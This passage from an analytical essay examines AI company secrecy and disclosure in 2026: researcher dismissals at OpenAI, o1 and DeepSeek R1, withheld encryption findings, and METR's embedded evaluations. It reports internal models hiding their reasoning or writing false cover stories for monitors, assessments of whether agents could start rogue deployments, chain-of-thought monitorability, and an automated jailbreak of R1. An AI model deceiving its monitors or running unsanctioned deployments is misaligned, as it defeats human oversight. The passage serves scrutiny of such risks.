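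The three researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, which they published on 8 October. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny leaking the story about Astra's design and say they don't know who did. Korbak also wrote on X that OpenAI had told him, orally and without details, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning easy to monitor. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

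Wang said OpenAI's stated reason in her case was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and when she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but they failed to. She then opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes. This should be easy to check, because her request to IT and her message to the executive would have left dated records.

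The other two cases are harder to judge. Korbak and colleagues write that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation "in real time". Korbak could therefore have broken a rule while sincerely trying to do his job. OpenAI may also have legal or privacy reasons for saying little about former employees. Because both the researchers and OpenAI have reputations to defend, outsiders would need more than their accounts. They would need to see the policy as it stood at the time and what Korbak sent to METR.

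The dispute revealed some information about OpenAI's research. The three wrote that Korbak had helped look for the cause of a "drop in CoT [chain-of-thought] monitorability in Astra-class models". This is on-the-record support for part of the leaked story, but the letter doesn't confirm that a new architecture caused the drop. The three also complained that the leak had damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits.

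The dismissals may also affect how much outsiders learn in future. Korbak and colleagues say their former coworkers are now afraid to speak, and Wang warned that others who raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups could be next. OpenAI had already dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in 2024 for alleged leaks, though Woo and Palazzolo could not establish what the two had leaked (*OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*). Even if OpenAI had good reasons each time, employees who don't know those reasons can't tell what they are allowed to say and will probably say less than the rules permit.

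Voluntary departures can also distort the evidence. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that of roughly 30 staff who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities), only about 16 remained. If the most worried people leave, a later survey of employees could find fewer complaints even though nothing has improved.

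### Will companies keep their best models to themselves?

Some of the best evidence on what researchers expect comes from people who weren't making a complaint. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier developers, four had done so before, and the rest came from universities, nonprofits and other companies.

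Field and colleagues asked whether companies would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 people who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six had mixed views, such as that it would depend on the company.

The reasons are at least as interesting as the totals:

| For keeping the models internal | Interviews | For releasing them | Interviews |
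|---|---|---|---|
| Public release would help competitors | 12 | Companies need revenue and investment | 10 |
| Computing power is scarce and worth more for the company's own research | 10 | Governments may step in | 7 |
| Others could copy or misuse the model | 6 | Some companies' culture or business model favours openness | 6 |

One former frontier researcher estimated that \$100,000 of computing power might do work worth \$1 million in researchers' salaries, so a company could lose money by selling that capacity to customers. A start-up founder disagreed, because AI companies have to keep showing their investors revenue growth. A PhD student expected companies to do both, keeping the strongest model for themselves and selling cheaper ones trained to imitate it.

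The study's sample is small and not random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only 25, about one in seven, took part. They found ten of the 25 through professional contacts and recommendations. They used Anthropic's model Claude to sort the answers for the totals. Their abstract also gives a higher figure, saying that 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to keep advanced coding and research systems increasingly for internal use. Even if everyone with mixed views leaned that way, the clear answers would add up to only 16, so the two figures probably measure slightly different things.

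The interviews are also forecasts. Many well-placed people found it plausible that companies would keep their best models to themselves, but this doesn't show that any company had decided to. Participants generally used "internal" to mean kept from the public, though not necessarily from government agencies. Still, one nonprofit researcher called internal-only use "a big risk factor, because there's just less information". Five participants said clearly, often without being asked, that they preferred transparency to fixed limits on what companies may develop. The most common suggestions included more information about internal deployment and compulsory reports on how far companies had automated AI research.

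In *Scoop*, a report for Axios, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen sources who said that by November 2026, many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' unreleased models could be released safely. The sources said these models were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some people reportedly wanted to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

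That is a lot of sources, and they have an understandable reason to stay anonymous less than two months after the dismissals at OpenAI. But Mills describes them as familiar with the internal debates, which could include people who have never tested the models. She doesn't say how many employees "many" is, and worried employees are more likely to call a journalist than contented ones. The headline describes models "too powerful to ever release", but the article says some insiders think the problem can be fixed. The one researcher she quotes was talking about the future, when models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us".

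Some of the claims also have less worrying explanations. Every developer has unfinished models that it wouldn't yet release, and staff are supposed to argue about them. Sceptical participants in Field and colleagues' study pointed out that companies which depend on investors have an incentive to exaggerate what their models can do.

In the replies that Mills quotes, neither company denies that the unreleased models are hard to control. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security. It also said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which is a good point against reserving dangerous models for internal use.

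Public evidence supports some of what insiders report. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so there is little doubt that the companies have stronger models than they sell. The claim that most needs corroboration is that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. If researchers know that a written explanation was false, they must have compared it with something else, such as the model's actions or its internal numbers. The companies could publish how often models did this, in which tests, and how researchers caught it, without explaining how they trained the models. That would also help outside researchers look for the same behaviour in models they can use.

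Named employees have expressed similar fears. In September Anthropic's alignment lead wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". That month Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* that Jacob Coxon had resigned after three years of research at Anthropic and OpenAI. Coxon accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by putting competition ahead of safety, and two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed. His warning is harder to dismiss because he gave up his job to make it, though he could be sincere and still be wrong.

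Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with his concerns and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. An employee can evidently start a political debate without publishing a paper. But the posts that Huamani quotes contain no test results, so they can't help Sanders decide which models to pause or when the pause could safely end.

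## Three cases: a hidden method, a published method and a withheld finding

In September 2024 OpenAI released a model that reasoned far better than its earlier ones, but kept the training method secret. Four months later DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published a method that achieved similar results, which gave outsiders an explanation of much the same advance. A harder case for supporters of publication came in December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses in encryption but withheld the details because attackers might use them.

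### OpenAI's o1

The 2024 model was o1-preview, an early version of o1. Before answering a question, it wrote a long chain of thought in which it tried an approach, looked for mistakes and sometimes started again. In its announcement, *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, OpenAI reported that o1 scored 74% on the 2024 AIME mathematics test, compared with 12% for GPT-4o.

OpenAI said it had trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at problems and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Two graphs showed accuracy rising with the computing power spent on training and with the time spent on each answer, but neither had numbers on its computing axis. OpenAI did not say what earned the reward, which problems it used or whether the model searched systematically through alternative solutions.

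OpenAI also hid most of the reasoning. It published a few complete examples, but users saw only a summary. OpenAI wanted to read the chain of thought for signs of manipulation, so it preferred not to train the model to make that text presentable, and it did not want to show users the text without that training. It also cited competitive advantage as a reason.

The safety reason is respectable, but it left OpenAI as the only reader. The company reported in the model's system card that an automatic monitor had flagged about 0.8% of roughly 100,000 responses as deceptive, but outsiders could not check what the monitor had missed.

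Other researchers tried to work out the method. Sasha Rush and Daniel Ritter of Cornell reviewed the clues that autumn in a lecture, *Speculations on Test-Time Scaling*, and described four candidates. OpenAI might have let the model attempt each problem many times and learn from the attempts that passed a check. It might have rewarded each correct step, searched through possible next steps as a chess program does, or trained the model to correct its own mistakes. Several teams built systems around step-by-step rewards and search.

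### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek posted its paper, *DeepSeek-R1*, on 20 January 2025 and released the model's weights with it. It had first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek started from a large model that had learned only to predict text, and repeated a simple procedure thousands of times:

1. Give the model a problem with a known answer and have it write several attempts, typically 16.
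2. Have an ordinary computer program mark each attempt. For mathematics, the program compares the final answer with the correct one. For programming, it runs the code on test cases.
3. Work out how much better or worse each attempt did than the rest of the group.
4. Adjust the model slightly, so that the better attempts become more likely and the worse ones less likely.

If attempt $i$ earns a reward $r_i$, its advantage over the group is

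$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore needs a starting model that occasionally succeeds.

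Nobody had to write out solutions or grade the reasoning. DeepSeek also avoided using a second AI model to grade these problems, because a model in training can learn to exploit the grader's mistakes. R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

But its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. To make R1, DeepSeek first trained the model on thousands of readable examples, then repeated the reinforcement learning with an extra reward for keeping to one language. It used the resulting model to produce about 600,000 correct solutions, added about 200,000 examples of writing and other tasks, and trained the original model on all of them. A last round of reinforcement learning also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 79.2% for the full version of o1.

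The reward for keeping to one language made the model's reasoning more readable but its task performance slightly worse. This is useful information for a legislator worried about unreadable reasoning. DeepSeek also reported that it had tried step-by-step rewards and search, two of the leading guesses about o1's method, and could not get either to work well.

### What outsiders did with the paper

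Within a week, Jiayi Pan and other researchers at Berkeley had reproduced the basic effect in a small model, TinyZero, for less than $30. The model learned a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target, and it began to check its own attempts. Hugging Face started a public project, Open-R1, to rebuild the parts that DeepSeek had not released.

Replicating DeepSeek's results on AIME, which is much harder than a number game, took longer. In March 2025, a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University reported in *DAPO* that a 32-billion-parameter model trained with DeepSeek's basic algorithm scored 30% on AIME 2024. DeepSeek had reported 47% for a model of the same size. The team had to make several changes to reach 50%, and it published them with its code and data.

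Outsiders corrected the paper as well. DeepSeek had reported that R1-Zero's habit of rechecking its work emerged in training. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), Zichen Liu and colleagues found signs of the habit in the starting model, before any reinforcement learning. They also showed that a detail of DeepSeek's algorithm encouraged long wrong answers, so R1-Zero's reasoning may have grown longer partly by accident. OpenAI had published too little about o1 for anyone to find a mistake of this kind.

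DeepSeek released neither its full training data nor its training code. After eight referees reviewed the paper, Nature published a revised version in September 2025 with more detail and a set of safety tests. During the review, DeepSeek responded to a suspicion that it had copied OpenAI. It said it had not deliberately trained R1 on the output of OpenAI's models, although web pages in the starting model's data contained some of that output. Readers cannot check this without the data.

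### The reaction to R1

On 27 January 2025 Nvidia's shares fell 17%, wiping out nearly $600 billion in market value, partly because investors thought AI might need fewer chips than they had assumed. Many cited a training cost of $5.6 million, which DeepSeek had published a month earlier in its report on V3, the model from which it built R1. DeepSeek calculated the figure by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, and said clearly that it left out earlier research and experiments. Investors reacted late to this public information, often without taking its main caveat into account.

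Politicians learned that a Chinese company was only months behind the American leaders despite U.S. limits on chip exports. President Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry. Senator Josh Hawley proposed a law to cut U.S. AI development off from China.

These reactions would probably have been somewhat better informed if OpenAI had published its method in September. Experts could then have told officials months earlier that a company with a good starting model might copy o1 at modest extra cost. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, wrote that DeepSeek had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1. But an OpenAI paper would not have explained how DeepSeek trained V3 so cheaply, which was what alarmed investors.

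Publishing the method would also have given DeepSeek and everyone else a four-month head start. How much OpenAI gained from secrecy is uncertain, because DeepSeek had published its reinforcement learning algorithm in February 2024, before o1 existed, and competitors learned from OpenAI's announcement that the general approach worked.

DeepSeek's paper did spread the capability. People could apply the method to any open-weight model and any task that a program can grade, which includes some kinds of hacking as well as mathematics. Releasing the weights carried a separate risk. Cisco researchers used an automated technique to get past R1's safeguards on all 50 harmful requests they tried.

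### Two encryption findings in one week

The December 2026 case is a closer comparison than o1 and R1 because the public learned of two AI discoveries about encryption within days of each other, one with full details and one with almost none.

On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical attack on lattice problems, the mathematics behind new encryption standards that should withstand quantum computers. It had shown the work to several outside cryptographers two weeks earlier, and they published their verdict the same day in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). (CIRG is the Cryptography Incident Review Group.) The number of steps in the attack is roughly

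$$n^{\,\text{poly}(k)\,\log n},$$

where $n$ is the size of each component in the encryption scheme, $k$ is the number of components and $\text{poly}(k)$ is a quantity that grows with $k$.

Cryptographers had expected the number of steps in an attack to grow much faster with $n$, so the result sounds alarming. But the standards keep $n$ at 256 and gain security by increasing $k$, which makes the exponent larger. If the exponent were only $\log_2 256 = 8$, the attack would take $256^8 = 2^{64}$ steps, which is feasible for a large organisation with ordinary computers. CIRG estimated that attacking even the smallest versions would take far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations, which no machine could ever perform. The next day, Ryan's *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026), from the security firm Trail of Bits, explained the result to people who run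 affected systems.

The other discovery became public on 2 December, when the National Security Agency (NSA) said that AI companies had disclosed weaknesses in encryption now in use. The NSA protects America's most sensitive networks and also breaks foreign codes. It urged the operators of those networks to move quickly to the new standards. The same day, it joined two other agencies in saying there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Garrett (2026) observed in *What do we do with keys?* that people had read the notice as meaning that all cryptography was broken, that everything was fine, or that it depended.

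In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, had "promptly" told the US government and had consulted it about what to disclose. The companies also said the weaknesses did not affect the new standards and were unrelated to the lattice work.

| | Lattice attack | Withheld weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
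| Algorithms | Two new standards, in theory only | Unnamed, but in use |
| Quantum computer needed? | Yes | Not disclosed |
| Cost of an attack | Far above $2^{1000}$ operations | Not disclosed |
| Who could check it | Any expert | People briefed in confidence |

### Reading the NSA's list

Experts looked for clues in the NSA's list of algorithms that operators should check for. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, noticed that the list included 256-bit elliptic curves, which are very commonly used for encryption on the web, while the agency still accepted larger curves and RSA, an older method. He concluded that the smaller curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less confident, because the NSA's earlier guidance had already favoured larger curves and RSA, so the agency would probably have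 written much the same list without any new attack.

*The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, Columbia University, 2026) took the continued approval of RSA as a sign that AI had made no progress on factoring, the problem on which RSA's security probably depends. But the head of Cloudflare, a large internet company that had been briefed, told people in a post to assume that the finding affected both RSA and elliptic curves (quoted in Tsai, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, 2026). He may have been giving cautious advice rather than describing the finding.

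Someone who correctly guessed the algorithm still wouldn't know how serious the problem was. The best publicly known attack on a 256-bit curve takes about $2^{128}$ steps. Cutting this to $2^{100}$ would excite mathematicians but endanger nobody for now, while cutting it to $2^{60}$ would expose ordinary web traffic to many attackers. People could describe either discovery as a weakness. Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that the lack of detail led to increasingly dire speculation, including fears that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending* that Bitcoin fell sharply and cybersecurity shares rose.

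The public could still debate questions such as how quickly to replace old encryption, whether AI companies should look for such weaknesses and who should decide when to reveal them. But it could not judge whether the official reassurance was right. It could not tell whether the companies had reported "promptly" either, because they also withheld the exact dates of discovery.

The experts best placed to help often could not speak. Soghoian (2026) writes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that those who knew the details had promised secrecy and risked losing access if they broke that promise. NIST, the agency responsible for America's civilian encryption standards, issued a short statement that named no algorithms.

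On 3 December, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, cleared up part of the confusion by saying that the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned different algorithms from the lattice paper. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. The public now had statements from two governments, two days before the companies issued their own. But the British agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and Whitehouse did not say which algorithms it affected or whether an attack would need a quantum computer, so his statement mainly reassured people who already trusted the agency.

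### Why security researchers wait

Under a custom called coordinated disclosure, a security researcher who discovers a flaw tells the people who can fix it, keeps quiet for an agreed period and then publishes. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally gives a software maker 90 days. The delay protects users while the maker prepares a fix. The deadline gives the maker a reason to hurry, and publication lets others check the fix and avoid the same mistake.

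Such secrets can be hard to keep once experts have a hint. In 2008 Dan Kaminsky discovered a serious flaw in the system that finds the numerical address of a website. Software makers released fixes together on 8 July, and Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate until he explained the flaw in August. One of them publicly guessed most of the details within two weeks.

Anthropic's lattice paper followed the custom quite closely, although there was nothing urgent to fix. In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, Knodel (2026) praised the outside reviewers and wished everyone else had waited for them. Rumours had spread during the two-week review, and the reviewers' new website promising a statement made them worse. Her advice to wait is sensible when people know an explanation is coming soon.

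The companies did not say when they would explain the other discovery. No single software maker can fix a weakness in the mathematics, and replacing an algorithm across the internet takes years. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, while Britain's deadline for its highest-priority systems is the end of 2030. If the companies wait until nearly everyone has moved, outsiders may learn little for years. Two companies found the weaknesses separately, so another developer, perhaps in a rival country, could find them too.

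Telling the NSA is also different from telling a software maker, because an agency that breaks codes may prefer to keep a weakness secret. The US government has a process for deciding whether to reveal flaws it finds, but Soghoian considers it biased towards secrecy and thinks it probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption. He asks whether the NSA already knew of these weaknesses, but offers no evidence that it did.

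The companies had good reason to withhold a working attack, but they could reveal more without publishing one. They could set a date for reconsidering the secrecy and, as CIRG asks of AI companies generally, report what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. A list of systems that resisted might help people work out which ones didn't, so the companies would have to choose its contents carefully.

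Outsiders can easily check some attacks once they have the code. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) discusses two attacks that Anthropic published in July, neither of which affected systems in use. One recovered the secret keys of a weakened version of a signature scheme within hours, so anyone could run the code and see whether it worked. The other was a subtler speed-up against a reduced version of a common cipher. Even if a computer has checked a proof of such a result, a human expert may have to confirm that it proves the right claim.

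The government may want more control in future. On 7 December, *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that the NSA might require security clearances for this research and a first look at the findings, and that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused work. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* adds that the agency was considering limits on what commercial users could do. Citizens can't weigh such rules properly while only the government and a few companies know how dangerous the attack is, although they can discuss the rules without seeing it.

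### Other causes, hindsight and selection

These cases show that outsiders can reproduce part of an advanced training method within days and find errors in it within weeks or months. They also show that independent cryptographers can calm a scare on the day a result appears if they have seen the mathematics. A few examples can't establish how often publication helps or whether the benefits usually exceed the harm.

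Besides having a published method, R1 differed from o1 in being free to download, cheap to use and Chinese, and DeepSeek's app had become hugely popular. In November 2024 the Allen Institute for AI had published *Tülu 3*, which described reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers and came with data and code, but markets and politicians took no notice. The R1 paper made the later debate better informed but probably didn't start it.

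The two encryption findings differ in more than secrecy. The lattice attack was harmless in practice, so its details were bound to be reassuring. If the companies had published the other discovery in full, experts would have understood it quickly, and the panic might have been worse. Officials also caused some of the confusion by calling for urgent action on the same day they said there was no immediate threat.

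Hindsight makes the choices look easier than they were. Readers now know that a simple method was enough to match o1, but in September 2024 nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether its unpublished details were trivial or dangerous. The encryption case may also look different in a year. People will say the secrecy was pointless if another country announces the same weaknesses next month, or that it worked if nobody finds them before 2030.

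All three cases are also famous, which makes them a poor sample. Thousands of AI papers appear every month without changing any public debate, and a company may have kept a discovery so quiet that nobody outside knows to study it.

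## What outside evaluators were allowed to see and say

Companies that will not publish their research can still show it to a few outsiders, who report what they find. Until recently, these evaluators often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, happened much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it. Some serious risks may also come from models that a company uses only internally, and others depend on its procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every deployment.

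In 2026 AI companies let several evaluators see more than this. Those cases are the best evidence so far on whether confidential access can replace publication.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, assesses whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR worked in five steps:

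1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their full chains of thought.
2. METR sent each company a questionnaire about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. Lawyers and communications staff looked over the answers.
3. METR tested the models and wrote a private report for each company.
4. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and it could have METR remove them or make them anonymous. Until it had approved some of these facts for release, it could also withdraw silently.
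5. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication. They could comment on it but had no right to block it.

The fifth step improved on earlier agreements, which required METR to submit some of its reports for approval, but it didn't become standard immediately. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post about the evaluation.

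Because companies had the right to withdraw silently, readers can't tell whether any started besides the four that finished. A company with alarming results would have had the most reason to leave, so the published findings could be more reassuring than the full set of results.

METR was frank about how much it depended on the companies' goodwill, and a reader commented under its summary that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". METR challenged a redaction only when it had a fairly strong reason, and mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the four companies, although a legislator might want to know which had the weakest safeguards.

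### What METR found out

METR concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company seriously tried to shut it down.

Before METR's *Progress Report*, no published paper had examined the internal models of four competitors at the same time. A year earlier, Stix and colleagues had found no public evidence on how carefully companies supervise the systems they use internally. The *Progress Report* provides some, describing monitoring systems that caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. The companies also told METR about incidents, some of which they had not made public, and about how they used agents in their own engineering work.

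Some of the most useful facts were about the models' design. METR learned that none of the companies' most capable models could complete long chains of reasoning without writing them down. The companies also said they had not deliberately trained the reasoning to look legible. This matters because a model that has learned to write presentable reasoning may leave out what its monitors most need to see. Outsiders could have guessed at these facts by testing public models, but only the companies could confirm them for internal models.

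METR wrote the *Progress Report* for its supporters, so the report emphasises the successes. Still, its claim that the access made a real difference is believable. METR could put a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed, because it had seen the strongest models, not just the ones on sale.

The assessment covered the four weeks to 16 March, and the report came out on 19 May, so the information was more than two months old when the public received it. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months, and it tentatively planned to repeat the assessment late in the year.

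### Questions that METR could not ask

METR had to decide roughly what it wanted to argue about risk before it wrote the questionnaire, which left little room for the open-ended questions Cotra would have liked to ask.

The answers had a similar problem. Lawyers and communications staff went over them before METR received what Cotra calls "a Very Official Response". In conversation, an engineer might have mentioned that a model had recently started behaving oddly after a change in its training, and a visitor could have asked what the change was. A written answer to a different question would probably not have mentioned the odd behavior at all.

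Confidentiality also kept METR from discussing its thinking openly as it worked. The few people who had seen all the material could discuss it with their peers only after the companies had decided what METR could disclose. By then it was late to discover that another fact would have been useful.

Outside evaluators may be limited to fixed questions and barred from discussing what they learn. Better access can largely solve the first problem, because an evaluator who works inside a company can follow up on a surprising remark. But that evaluator also sees more secrets that they can't discuss, so access can't solve the second problem.

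### Two versions of one risk report

Anthropic writes a detailed risk report for internal use and publishes a version with some material removed. In the August 2026 report, the company claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) read the internal version and assessed that claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

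Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, not because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

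Nobody who read only the public version could have known this. Readers could have got too favourable an impression even if everything Anthropic published was true. Anthropic may have had a good reason for leaving the examples out, since describing what a monitor misses could help someone evade it. But the people deciding whether to trust the monitoring needed to know whether the missing examples made it look better or worse, and they learned this only because METR told them.

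Anthropic deserves some credit for not vetoing the review or redacting any part of it, though it had the right to do both. It suggested minor changes, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not alter their conclusions. But readers still don't know what the examples were or how many there were. An academic who wanted to argue that METR had overreacted, or that the monitoring was even worse than METR thought, would have no examples to examine.

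Jurkovic and colleagues also relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and they describe their work as relatively lightweight. If Anthropic's staff had overlooked a problem, or left it out of both versions, the reviewers would have had little chance of finding it.

A second difference between the two versions emerged in November. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares their accounts of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In the public version, Anthropic described the speedup as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version's figures for one leading indicator.

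Both statements can be true, since 1.97 is less than 2. But "about two, and possibly more" would have given a legislator a much better idea of Anthropic's view. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

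Reviewers can sometimes get a company to correct its account. When METR (2026) reviewed the same part of Anthropic's February report, it posted its original review and an updated one, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines described in the update.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's most thorough investigation so far reached a striking conclusion but gave outsiders relatively little evidence to read. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the arrangements. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff were at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

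METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

Readers could examine part of the case. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines results from many tests, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's older scores had been too low or its models were less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

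METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk and publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

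Anthropic's reason is serious. If the redacted material explained how the company had doubled its pace, publishing it might have helped every competitor do the same, which is Bostrom's worry about racing. But many people should examine this evidence. METR notes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. Other experts could have suggested an interpretation that neither group had considered.

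In November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee responsible for business and science, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continued to assess.

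White did not offer the committee a confidential reading either. Because the company could choose who saw the evidence, a nonprofit saw it but an elected committee did not. People who favour confidential disclosure over publication, though, usually imagine that somebody accountable to the public will see the evidence.

The report still had an effect. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes concern about how close companies are to having AI build its own successors, and links to people who called for new regulation after METR's findings. A credible conclusion presented without most of its evidence can evidently start a debate, but it is less helpful for deciding what regulation should require.

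### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon made a similar pledge. Their companies kept these promises to different degrees.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company wants to be publicly accountable, but that some relevant information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people if published. Anthropic therefore shows the information to evaluators and lets them publish evidence and conclusions. A Ukrainian news story, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), quotes the main terms of Anthropic's agreement with METR. Six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment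 teams, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduces the four assessors the company chose in November (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) and the rules they work under. Each has a narrower job than METR has at Anthropic. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and will choose its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers improve safety, but it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz (2026) remarks in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks a lot like contract work.

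Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give enough detail for a comparison with Anthropic's terms:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Subject | Models, safety practices and risk management | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
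| What the company can remove | Material in predefined categories, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the evaluator can say about removals | What kind they were and whether they were justified | How they affect its conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

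Anthropic gave up any right to veto METR's reports under this agreement. OpenAI's assessors also publish independently, but Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will test at least one such model and give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The public will see Transluce's results only for released models, which outsiders can already test to some extent.

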